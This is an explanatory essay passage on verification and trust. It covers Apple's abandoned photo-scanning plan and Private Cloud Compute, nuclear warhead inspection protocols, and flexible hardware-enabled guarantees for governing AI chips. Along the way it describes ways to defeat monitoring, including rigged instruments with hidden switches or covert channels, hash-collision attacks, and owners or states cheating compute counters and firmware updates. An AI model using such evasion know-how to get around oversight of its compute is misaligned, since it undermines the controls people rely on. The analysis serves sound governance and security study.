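| Vouchers reveal nothing about photos that don't match | Mathematics |
| Fewer than 30 matches unlock no pictures | Mathematics, with a threshold that Apple chose |
| The phone checks only photos on their way to iCloud | iPhone software, which Apple can update |
| Every listed hash comes from two jurisdictions | Apple's procedure, which auditors could check |
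| Every listed hash is of an abuse image | The organisations that supply the hashes |
| Reviewers report nothing except abuse images | Apple's instructions to its staff |

### Could it search for anything?

Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets* with 13 others, including Ross Anderson and Carmela Troncoso. The paper argued that only policy kept such a system from searching for other material that interested governments, and that an update could extend it from photos to text, voice or video. Educated Guesswork points out that the system treats every entry as just an image. Apple could have used it to find everyone with a copy of a particular digital artwork.

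Abelson and colleagues doubted that the two-jurisdiction rule would stop a determined state. They asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus both submitted the same hashes. A state acting alone could also try a subtler attack, altering a real abuse image until it had the same hash as, say, a photo of the Tiananmen protests, then circulating the altered image. Child-safety organisations in two countries might then list it in good faith. Phones would flag the protest photo, and an audit would find nothing wrong. Apple's reviewers would still see a protest instead of child abuse, so the attack would fail unless someone also controlled or coerced them.

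In its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), Apple replied that it "would refuse such demands" and would not expand the system for any government. The company had some credibility because, as the blog Cryptography Engineering recalls, it had fought the US government's demand in 2016 for help bypassing the encryption on a suspected terrorist's iPhone. But Abelson and colleagues cite two cases in which Apple gave way. It moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres run by a state-owned company, and in September 2021 it removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

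In 2009 China required all new PCs to include Green Dam, which the government advertised as a pornography filter. The software also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Apple's design was far more careful, but users would have found it harder to discover what was on Apple's list because the cryptography hid the entries.

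Apple suspended the plan on 3 September 2021, saying that it would take more time to gather input and make improvements, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple postpones new features to detect child sexual abuse material* (2021). KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* reported that the company abandoned the plan in December 2022. When the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, pressed it to reconsider, Apple (2023) repeated its critics' argument, asking how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. In 2021, Apple had responded to that concern by offering audits and its own assurances.

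### What the proofs left out

Apple published a formal security proof with the plan. *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, 2026) found that critics had largely accepted the proof. The critics objected instead that the system required too much trust in Apple's staff and gave users no way to detect abuse.

The paper divides a system into three layers: the part that cryptographers prove secure, the software that feeds data into it, and the decisions people make. It contrasts the claim that Apple's system reveals only abuse images with the claim that it reveals only images that someone at NCMEC has labelled as abuse. The proof supports something close to the second claim, because it takes the list of labelled images as given. Only the first claim would have reassured the public, but no proof about hashes could establish it.

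Canetti and colleagues also found a leak that had gone unnoticed through years of debate. To save storage space, Apple uses *convergent encryption*, which derives a file's key from the file itself, so two people who store the same picture have identical encrypted copies. Someone who has a known abuse image can encrypt it and search the servers for the same result, which could identify a user with only one match. The threshold would still work as proved, but convergent encryption would reveal matches that the threshold was meant to hide.

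In 2021 Apple also held the keys to the photos in iCloud, so it could already have scanned them on its own servers. The vouchers limited what Apple could learn through the scanning system, but not its direct access to the photos. Rescorla guessed in Educated Guesswork that the company was preparing to give up those keys. According to Cult of Mac, Apple did so in December 2022 for users who opted in to Advanced Data Protection, a feature it launched the day it abandoned the scanning plan.

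### A server that Apple cannot log in to

That kind of encryption doesn't work for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, because a server has to read a question to answer it. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that homomorphic encryption, which lets computers work on data without decrypting it, is still too slow for large language models. Apple therefore needed servers that could read users' data without letting Apple's staff read it.

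Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, describes servers with no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to log in and run commands. Only measurements that Apple specifies in advance can leave the machine. The server deletes a user's data after answering, and each restart destroys the keys to anything left in its storage.

A company could make all these claims about an ordinary cloud service, and its customers would have to believe them. Apple added a way to check them, which uses attestation:

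1. Apple enters the hashes of each software version in a public log. The log is append-only, which means that nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence.
2. Each server attests to the hashes of the software it is running.
3. The user's phone compares these hashes with the log, and encrypts its request only for servers whose software is listed.

A government might order Apple to run a version of its Private Cloud Compute software that saved one person's requests. That person's phone would send nothing to it unless Apple listed it in the log, where researchers around the world could see that a new version existed. Apple could still write bad software, but the log makes it much harder to use that software secretly. Nvidia's customers have no equivalent assurance about their chips' firmware.

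The design also makes it hard to target a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and single-use credentials show that a request is legitimate without revealing who sent it. The phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, so an attacker who took over one server would get a small share of everyone's requests and could not direct a chosen person's requests to it.

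### What outsiders can check

Researchers can download the server software and run it on a Mac in Apple's virtual research environment. They can check its hashes against the log and search it for code that saves or leaks data. Apple also publishes some of the source code and pays for reports of serious flaws. Trail of Bits called the design exceptional and described cloud AI security as an unsolved problem.

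Apple's policy promise is to publish each version of the Private Cloud Compute software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. The built-in limit is that phones check whether a version is in the log. They don't check whether anyone has examined it, so a harmful version could handle requests for weeks before researchers saw the code.

The phone's check is part of the iPhone's operating system, which Apple writes and updates, so a new version could skip it. Researchers would have a good chance of noticing, because they study the system closely and Apple distributes the same one to everyone. But much of the system is closed source, and researchers might notice the change only after phones had sent their data.

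Users also have to trust the hardware. The phone relies on a certificate from Apple to confirm that a server's keys belong to a genuine machine. If Apple certified a key that it kept somewhere else, it could use that key to sign a list of approved hashes while a different program read the requests. To guard against tampering, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects the machines again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors this process, but everyone else has to rely on the observer and Apple because they cannot inspect the servers themselves.

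### The 2026 flaw and the move to Google's data centres

In May 2026, MITRE's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) disclosed a flaw that could leak sensitive information to an attacker with a privileged position on the network. The flaw was in the program that installs software while a server starts up. Cyber Security News reported that this program examined only the first four bytes of an incoming file when choosing how to unpack it. A malicious file could exploit this to write data where it did not belong, with full administrator rights.

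The attacker could then redirect the server's usage data to an outside machine, according to ThreatCluster. The data included the length of requests and the time they took, which might help identify users, but not the questions or answers. Drinor Selmanaj found the flaw using Apple's research environment and received $150,000. Apple has since fixed it.

The case supports Apple's decision to open the software to outsiders, because one of them found a serious mistake that the company's own reviews had missed. It also shows that the log does not protect users from flaws in Apple's own software, since servers running the flawed software could attest correctly and phones would accept them. The people most likely to have a privileged position on a data centre's network are those who run it, and the design is supposed to keep them out.

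In mid-2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would go to Google's cloud instead of Apple's own data centres. The servers there use Nvidia AI chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. A record of software versions does not protect against swapped hardware, so Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

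Two roots are better than one because a thief who steals one company's keys can't forge the whole attestation. They offer less protection against a government, since Apple, Google, Nvidia and Intel are all American companies and the US government could give orders to all four. Apple's photo-scanning plan had at least required two jurisdictions. The new system was also incomplete at launch, and Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

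### Britain orders a limit removed

Advanced Data Protection was a stronger limit than anything in the photo plan. Normally, Apple holds keys to a user's iCloud backups and photos and can decrypt them in response to a legal order. With the feature on, only the user's devices hold the keys, so Apple cannot decrypt the data even if ordered to.

In February 2025 the Washington Post revealed that Britain's Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data. The Home Office issued the order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which bars companies from disclosing such demands. The order purportedly covered everything that anyone in the world had uploaded, according to the technology blog Of Course I'm Right.

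Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. The company said it had never built a back door and never would. It kept that promise, but the photos and backups of British users without the protection stayed readable to Apple and therefore available to police with a warrant. Some data, including iMessages, remained end-to-end encrypted.

Apple could not switch the feature off for people in Britain who already used it, because it did not have their keys. It said that they would eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep using iCloud. The encryption therefore protected existing data even after Apple had decided to withdraw the feature, and Apple could not withdraw it without users knowing, although the order that led to the withdrawal was secret.

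Apple could still have complied by writing an iPhone update that copied the keys from users' devices. Only Apple's refusal prevented this, because the encryption would not have stopped such an update.

Apple challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret. That August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, covering only British users' data. Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable to new users in Britain.

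## Nuclear inspections that hide the warhead's design

Outsiders can study the software on Apple's AI servers, but Apple builds and certifies the machines, so everyone else has to trust its hardware. For more than thirty years, nuclear scientists have worked on the harder problem of building an instrument that two rival states could both trust. An inspector needs evidence that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but the host, the state that owns the warhead, must not reveal the amount, composition or arrangement of the nuclear material inside.

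The host, like a chip owner, fears that the inspection instrument will leak secrets, while the inspector, like a chip's verifier, fears that the host has rigged it to indicate a warhead where there is none.

### What treaties have checked so far

Treaties between the United States and Russia have avoided this problem by limiting deployed weapons, which inspectors can count by the missile silos, submarines and bombers that hold them. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued that a treaty that also covered warheads in storage would need new methods.

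New START, a 2010 treaty between the two countries, did provide for radiation detectors, but for an easier task. According to Newswise, the detectors measured neutrons to confirm that objects were non-nuclear, so there was no warhead design to protect. Inspectors who supplied their own measuring system had to send it to the host country 30 days before a visit. The host could use that time to check the system for hidden transmitters, but also to tamper with it.

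No treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring it. Proposed methods for doing so have not advanced beyond laboratory tests and exercises. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) notes that decades of research have not produced a fully satisfactory protocol.

### An instrument that answers only yes or no

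The oldest approach is the *information barrier*, a sealed system that measures secret data, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only a pass or a fail. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed one between 1996 and 2002 in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the two states wanted a way to place secret forms of nuclear material from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring.

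Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design, which checks three things:

- whether the container holds plutonium;
- whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in plutonium made for weapons;
- whether the mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

If the ratio is 0.06, the inspector learns only that it is below 0.1. The computers have no hard drives. Their software sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, and they keep secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

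The instrument's two modes give the inspector some protection. In open mode, used for unclassified samples, the inspector can see all the raw data, while secure mode shows only a yes or no. The measuring computers receive no signal about which mode is on, so a program written to cheat could not use one to give false answers only in secure mode. But the test samples may differ considerably from the secret items, and a program might detect the difference from the radiation.

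American scientists built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier hid the information needed to find the cause. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host read error codes on a private display, but the display would have been another component for the inspector to worry about.

The Initiative ended for political reasons before the instrument entered service. New governments in both countries decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away", as Shea puts it. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the Initiative's model agreement could still be the basis for a real one. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated another prototype in 2009.

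Even a perfect version would have missed some cheating. If the mass threshold is 2 kg and a warhead contains 4 kg, the host could remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. Glaser and colleagues object that once the two sides have agreed on thresholds, the host knows exactly what it can divert without detection. The alternative is to compare each new item with a *template*, a detailed measurement of a trusted warhead. This catches more kinds of cheating, but someone has to store the template, which is itself secret.

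### Why neither side trusted the electronics

Most information barriers relied on ordinary commercial computers. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) lists designs with Intel 386 and 486 processors, and a later American one that ran Windows XP. Someone could hide a switch among millions of transistors or lines of code. A host could program the instrument to show a pass whenever the operator held down the start button for five seconds. An inspector could make the result light come on slightly early or late to signal the exact plutonium ratio, the kind of covert channel that also worries chip owners.

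The inspector would want to take the instrument apart after the measurement, when the host could no longer change it. But by then the instrument has handled secret data, and the host can't be certain that none remains inside. According to Kütt and Glaser, nobody has demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a real warhead and that would also give an inspector high confidence in the result.

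### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began designing an information barrier together. They tested it in June 2009 in an exercise based on an invented treaty. Norway played Torland, a nuclear state dismantling its "Odin" bombs, and Britain played Luvania, which sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

The instrument showed a green light if it detected the declared material and a red one if not, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). The inspectors used it four times as the item moved through the dismantlement process, and it showed green each time. They also marked the seals on rooms and containers with glitter in glue, which forms a random pattern that a host would struggle to copy, but some seals peeled off the painted walls.

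Both teams finished with high confidence, but the exercise skipped some of the hardest parts. The host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the teams only pretended to check it for tampering. The green light also could not show that the object had ever been an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem". Inspectors can follow a sealed container through every stage of dismantlement and still not know whether it held a real warhead at the start.

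A second exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment with the roles reversed, went worse. The host withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors could not judge how the host might fool the detector, and so never settled on an inspection strategy. They knew too little about the detector's surroundings for a better instrument to have solved this.

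The partners improved the instrument and in 2012 tested a version on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They also wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in a low-level one, to learn which was easier to check. In 2015 they still described the instrument as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

### Joint design and random selection

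Each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private, and only one of them can be. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around this that uses several identical copies:

1. The two sides design the instrument together and allow no part that either of them doesn't understand.
2. The host checks several copies for leaks.
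3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home.
4. The inspector's own laboratory examines the copy taken home.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The copy the inspector takes home has never been near a warhead, so it holds no secrets and the inspector can take it apart. The host doesn't know in advance which copy the inspector will use and which one they will take home. If the host presents ten copies and rigs five, its cheating succeeds only if the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home an unrigged one, a chance of 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. No other number of rigged copies gives the host better odds. If the inspector takes home three copies instead of one, the host's best chance falls to about 13%, which it gets by rigging two.

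This calculation assumes that the laboratory always recognises a rigged copy and that nobody alters the copies after the choice. The second is hard to guarantee when the chosen instrument stays in the host's building, perhaps far from the border. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues therefore say in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that the method "changes the problem" rather than solving it. The inspector gains time and a private laboratory, but has to rely on seals and surveillance to protect the chosen copy.

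Exercises have made some use of this method. In the difficult 2010 exercise, the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but agreed to random selection, according to a UK Government presentation (2012). Plans to sample AI chips for destructive inspection rely on the same reasoning.

### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier collects the secret and then has to protect it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a measurement in which no detector records the secret by itself.

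The method sends a beam of fast neutrons through the warhead towards an array of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets of superheated liquid, and a neutron that strikes one can turn it into a visible bubble. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, without the inspector present, so that they already contain some bubbles. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, give the rule for each detector:

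preload + expected count from a genuine warhead = agreed total.

The agreed total is the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam, which is 1,000 in this example. The fake has a lighter material in front of detector B, so more neutrons get through.

| Detector | Host's preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
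| B | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,150 |
| C | 180 | 820 | 1,000 | 820 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspector counts 1,000 bubbles in every detector, a number both sides knew in advance. With the fake, detector B has 150 extra. Real counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the average, which is about 32 here. The excess is nearly five times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

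The preloads have to vary at random too. If the host put exactly 650 bubbles in B and exactly 180 in C, all the variation in the totals would come from the warhead measurement. B's total would typically vary by about 19 (the square root of 350) and C's by about 29 (the square root of 820). After many repeats, an inspector could work out the secret counts from that variation. If the host instead makes the preloads with a neutron source, they add their own random variation, and every total varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000).

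### How the inspector catches a false preload

A dishonest host could prepare detectors to match the fake, with a preload of 500 in B instead of 650. To prevent this, the inspector brings in a reference warhead, ideally one chosen at random from a deployed missile. The host presents two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which to use on the reference and which on the item under inspection. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will pair the sets with the wrong objects and the totals will be uneven. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, a cheating host's chance of escaping detection every time falls to 1 in 32.

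*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates the host's odds of escaping detection with larger groups. Suppose there is one reference and nine other items, all of them fake, and that the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time. There is a 10% chance that every detector set goes to the right object. In the other 90% of cases, the host escapes only if the test misses the mismatch, which adds 9 percentage points. The host would therefore escape detection 19% of the time in one round and about 4% in two.

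Philippe and colleagues also built the system, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead, with seven detectors behind them. They added up ten exposures of about four minutes each to reach a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the inspected cubes matched the reference, the totals were the same across detectors apart from random variation. They then tried four altered patterns. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one all showed up clearly.

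Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. A rule strict enough to catch this swap in one test would also fail about 1.3% of genuine items, because their results would be at least as uneven by chance. More exposures would make the swap easier to detect. The experiment used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy, so it confirmed the principle but did not show that the method could detect every realistic way of altering a warhead.

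### When the preload leaks

The host makes the preload itself, so it doesn't have to trust the inspector's software or a chipmaker to keep the design secret. But the design stays secret only if the inspection goes as planned. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see 400 bubbles in detector A, subtract that from 1,000 and learn the secret count of 600. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues use this case in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, to show that any mismatch exposes part of the preload. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal a little information, and small errors could add up over many inspections.

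In the protocol Philippe and colleagues describe, both sides monitor the neutron source with their own equipment. The host could also shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so an odd result would show that something was wrong but not where. These precautions reduce the leak without removing it. An inspector would also like to see the system reject a fake, but that would reveal part of the preload.

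The method also compares objects without identifying them. Marleau and colleagues point out that ten empty containers would match one another perfectly. The result therefore depends on the reference warhead, which has to be available at every inspection under seals that the inspector trusts. This leaves the initialization problem from the UK–Norway exercises unsolved.

Sandia Lab News (2017) also objects that the host controls so much of the process that the inspector may doubt whether the measurement is genuine. Random choice partly addresses this. The detectors' lack of electronics also helps, because inspectors can take spare detectors home and retest used ones with a neutron source. Sandia's alternative, CONFIDANTE, compares two objects through a rotating mask whose halves are opposites, so the combined signal stays flat if the objects are identical.

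Another method hides the warhead's design by sending neutrons through both the inspected item and a filter whose composition the inspector doesn't know. In the experiment reported in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the inspector can estimate only the combined mass of the two, which sets an upper limit on what the item contains. According to the paper's calculations, one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make that limit too loose to help a spy.

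### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser returned to the information barrier but replaced its modern electronics with an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so both sides could compare a 6502 with a public design.

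The processor's age helps. A 6502 has so little computing power that a hidden program would be hard to fit in, and whoever made the chip decades ago could hardly have sabotaged it to defeat an inspection that nobody had yet designed.

The prototype measures gamma rays and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. For each range, it takes the difference between the measured count and the template's count, squares it and divides by the template's count. If the template's count is 10,000 and the item's is 10,600, that range scores 36. The computer adds the 12 scores and fails the item if the sum is above a limit, which was 100 in the tests. In 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, the scores clearly separated the two. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and the program is about 4,000 bytes long.

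Some problems remain even at this scale. A host could put a modern chip inside an old case, so Kütt and Glaser plan to examine processors with X-ray microscopes or find ways to confirm their age. The prototype also uses a modern power-supply module, which they say simpler parts could replace. Unlike the bubble detectors, the prototype has to store a secret template.

AI chips do far more work than this approach could check. An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502, and no group of hobbyists could rebuild one by hand. An old computer also couldn't repeat an AI calculation to check whether the chip's owner had reported it honestly. Even at a million operations per second, which is more than the Apple IIe can manage, it would take about 32 years to repeat one second of work by a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second.

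Simple electronics could still handle slow tasks, such as recording a data centre's power use, and passive optical splitters can copy network traffic without a processor. But analysing that traffic or rerunning part of a training job requires modern chips. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, expects nuclear inspections to follow the same trend, with more intrusive checks needing more complex and specialised equipment. A chip made specially for inspections also lacks the advantage of an old chip, because its manufacturer knows what it is for and could sabotage it.

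## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and checking the silicon

The most ambitious proposal for AI chips, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), depends on a purpose-built inspection device of this kind. The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing a small monitoring processor in with every AI chip. Rival states have no third party that they would all trust to inspect each other's data centres, so the processor would fill that role. It would check a claim or a rule on the spot and report only the result.

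"Flexible" means that the rules can change after the chips are in use. This makes the device useful against unforeseen dangers, but many of its limits last only as long as the people who can change the rules want them to.

### A processor in a sealed box

The *guarantee processor* would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read the data and instructions passing either way. It would encrypt outgoing data for the intended recipient and sign statements about the chip's work. It could be much simpler than the AI chip, and its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets.

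*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part, favours putting the guarantee processor on the data path, so that nothing reaches the AI chip without passing through it. The AI chip can then stay a black box, but the guarantee processor has to keep up with the traffic. Encrypting and authenticating one byte takes roughly 75 operations. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips, so protecting that link would take about 6.8 × 10^13 operations a second, or 3% of the chip's computing power. Protecting the traffic with its memory would take 11%, and protecting the slower connection to the wider network would take 0.5%. The network card handles that slower connection, and *Technical Options* considers it the most promising part for outside developers to modify, though they would probably need help from chipmakers or data-centre operators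 to deploy it.

The enclosure would protect both processors from physical tampering, such as drilling or probing. In one design, its walls contain a fine conducting mesh, and any cut changes the mesh's electrical resistance. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery would keep them running if someone unplugged the server. If it detected an intrusion, the enclosure would wipe all secrets from both chips, including the key used to sign claims. It could also ruin the AI chip, for example by discharging large capacitors through it.

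Sealing an AI chip this well would be difficult. In April 2025, four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Even so, according to *Technical Options*, states could probably open the best current enclosures. AI chips are also harder to seal because their heat has to escape through the enclosure wall, and Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

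A box that only shows signs of tampering would be easier to build. It would be enough for verification if inspectors could examine the chips, because an owner who opened thousands of boxes would probably leave traces. Ansari likewise argues that protection against states only needs to ensure that an attack leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. But evidence is not enough if the chip itself has to enforce a rule, because an owner who no longer cared about getting caught could cut out the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. The scattered licence blocks that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes would make that harder, but they only allow or block work and do not report what the work is.

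### One claim from chip to verifier

Suppose a company has trained a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and wants to prove that the total was below 10^25, the EU's threshold, without revealing it. The difficulty is counting across thousands of chips that pass results back and forth. In outline, the flexHEG method has six steps:

1. The operator turns every device off and on again to clear old data. Each guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its counter to zero.
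2. The guarantee processor adds to the counter as its AI chip works.
3. When the AI chip sends results to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log with the count for every chip that may have contributed to them.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When training ends, a guarantee processor adds up the counts in its log. If the total is below 10^25, it signs a statement to that effect and names the finished model by its hash.
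6. The owner passes the statement to the verifier, who checks the signature with the device's public key.

The log prevents double counting. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B's count would be 3,000, including A's 2,000, and A would add its 2,000 again and report 5,000. The log shows that 2,000 of B's 3,000 came from A, so A reports 3,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a million chips would need a log of about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

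The verifier learns that the total was below 10^25, but not that it was 6 × 10^24. That privacy holds for a single question, but a verifier who could pick a new threshold each time could halve the range of possible totals with every answer. Ten answers would narrow the range from 10^25 to about 10^22. The owner therefore needs a limit on the number of questions as well as on what each answer reveals.

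An owner could also cheat by training a model up to the limit, saving it, and feeding it into a new run as if it were training data. One remedy is for an auditor to inspect samples of the data and certify its hash, but this exposes some of the data. Another is to make all outside data wait before the chips may use it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and more than two years. The wait exposes no data, but it would also delay an honest company that wanted to train on last week's news.

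Some questions can't be settled with any such counter. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for vulnerabilities. The calculation is the same whether the user means to fix the vulnerabilities or exploit them, so the device can't distinguish the two uses.

### What no update could change

The clearest built-in limit in the design is on the tamper response. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the wiping mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. A government that held every update key could rewrite the guarantee processor's firmware, but it still could not make the enclosure destroy the chip. An inspector could confirm this limit by checking that the guarantee processor has no connection through which to send the command.

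The separation rules out remote destruction, but not remote shutdown. Under one option, the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip unless the owner installs a signed update at set intervals, such as every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chip by not signing the next one. Petrie and colleagues point out that withholding permission is the only reliable way to shut a chip down remotely, because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block an order to stop. A blocked chip is about as useless to a data centre as a destroyed one, although a newly signed update could make it work again.

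Owners would be much safer if the device could only verify claims about the chip's work, without being able to block that work or force an update. An update that required more data would then affect only the owners who installed it. Petrie and colleagues consider this the most realistic way to stop a chip from forcing its owner to report. A government could still order owners to install the update, but the chip would not install it automatically. The drawback is that owners could also decline updates that fix security flaws.

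Dalrymple's original vision went further by having chips enforce the rules themselves and report nothing, so the authorities would not need to know who owned each chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no update could require chips to report. This would have turned the system's most important policy promise into a built-in limit.

Petrie and colleagues concluded that at least the early versions could not achieve it. Someone would have to define "phoning home" or "backdoor" so exactly that a permanent layer of firmware could recognise it in future code. That layer would have to be right the first time, because nobody could repair it. Early enclosures would also need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of who has which chips and where. The register would restore much of the information that the original plan kept from the authorities.

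### Who may change the rules

The guarantee processor would accept an update only with enough valid signatures, so the signatures it requires determine who has power over whom. The processor might hold the public keys of five states and require four to sign, or it might accept the owner's signature alone.

| Who must sign | Who can impose a new rule | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | The owner | The owner |
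| One government | That government | That government |
| Any four of five states | Any four, even against the fifth | Any two |
| All five states | Only all five together | Any one |

The signature check is a built-in limit because nobody can install an update without four of the keys. Which updates four states will agree to sign depends on politics. An update can also change the rule for accepting later updates, so four states could vote to lower the requirement to three signatures.

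In the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest as a starting point that all of a small group of major states or blocs should have to sign a rule. A rule that served only one state's political aims would then probably fail. But the state least worried about a danger would also determine how strict the rules against it are.

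If updates also expire, any state's veto could lock every chip in the system, because the current firmware might expire before the states agree on the next version. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism could refuse to sign in order to shut down its rivals while its own data centres kept running.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the signers, such as a majority, extend the current version. With five states, three signatures would keep the chips running. This would allow a different kind of cheating. A group large enough to grant extensions could publicly agree to a stricter version, then secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Chips could attest to the version they run, but a state might claim that any chips missing from the count had been lost in transit.

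A *baseline ruleset* would limit the signers' power more firmly. It would let a chip work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities had once approved, even if the signatures lapsed. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. Because no later vote could take these permissions away, nobody could reliably close a loophole in them either.

### The charge of abuse

Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide regime for controlling computing "would have significant potential for abuse". Ross Anderson warned that trusted computing would cause owners to lose control of their machines. His warning applies even more strongly to a flexHEG chip with an enforced ruleset, because the chip's purpose is to obey the signers over the owner.

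Aarne and Petrie reply, in part, that enforcement should exist only on specialised AI chips and never on personal devices. A phone without a guarantee processor can't enforce anyone's ruleset, so the hardware itself protects its owner from such enforcement. But keeping guarantee processors out of future personal devices depends on a policy promise.

They also argue that a device used purely for verification would not allow arbitrary surveillance, because users would know what they were proving and could refuse. This is largely right about the chip, but it assumes that owners can read every message before it leaves and that the random part of a signature doesn't hide anything. A right to refuse is also worth less when refusing has consequences. For example, Nvidia's monitoring tool stopped being optional for foreign cloud companies that want its chips.

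The main safeguard for enforced rules is that several major states would have to consent to them. This protects the states from one another, but it gives less protection to a company or political movement that all of them dislike. For example, five governments might agree on a rule against models that help people evade censorship. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a separate option, in which each device needs a licence from the government of the country where it operates, would give that government direct power over individual users.

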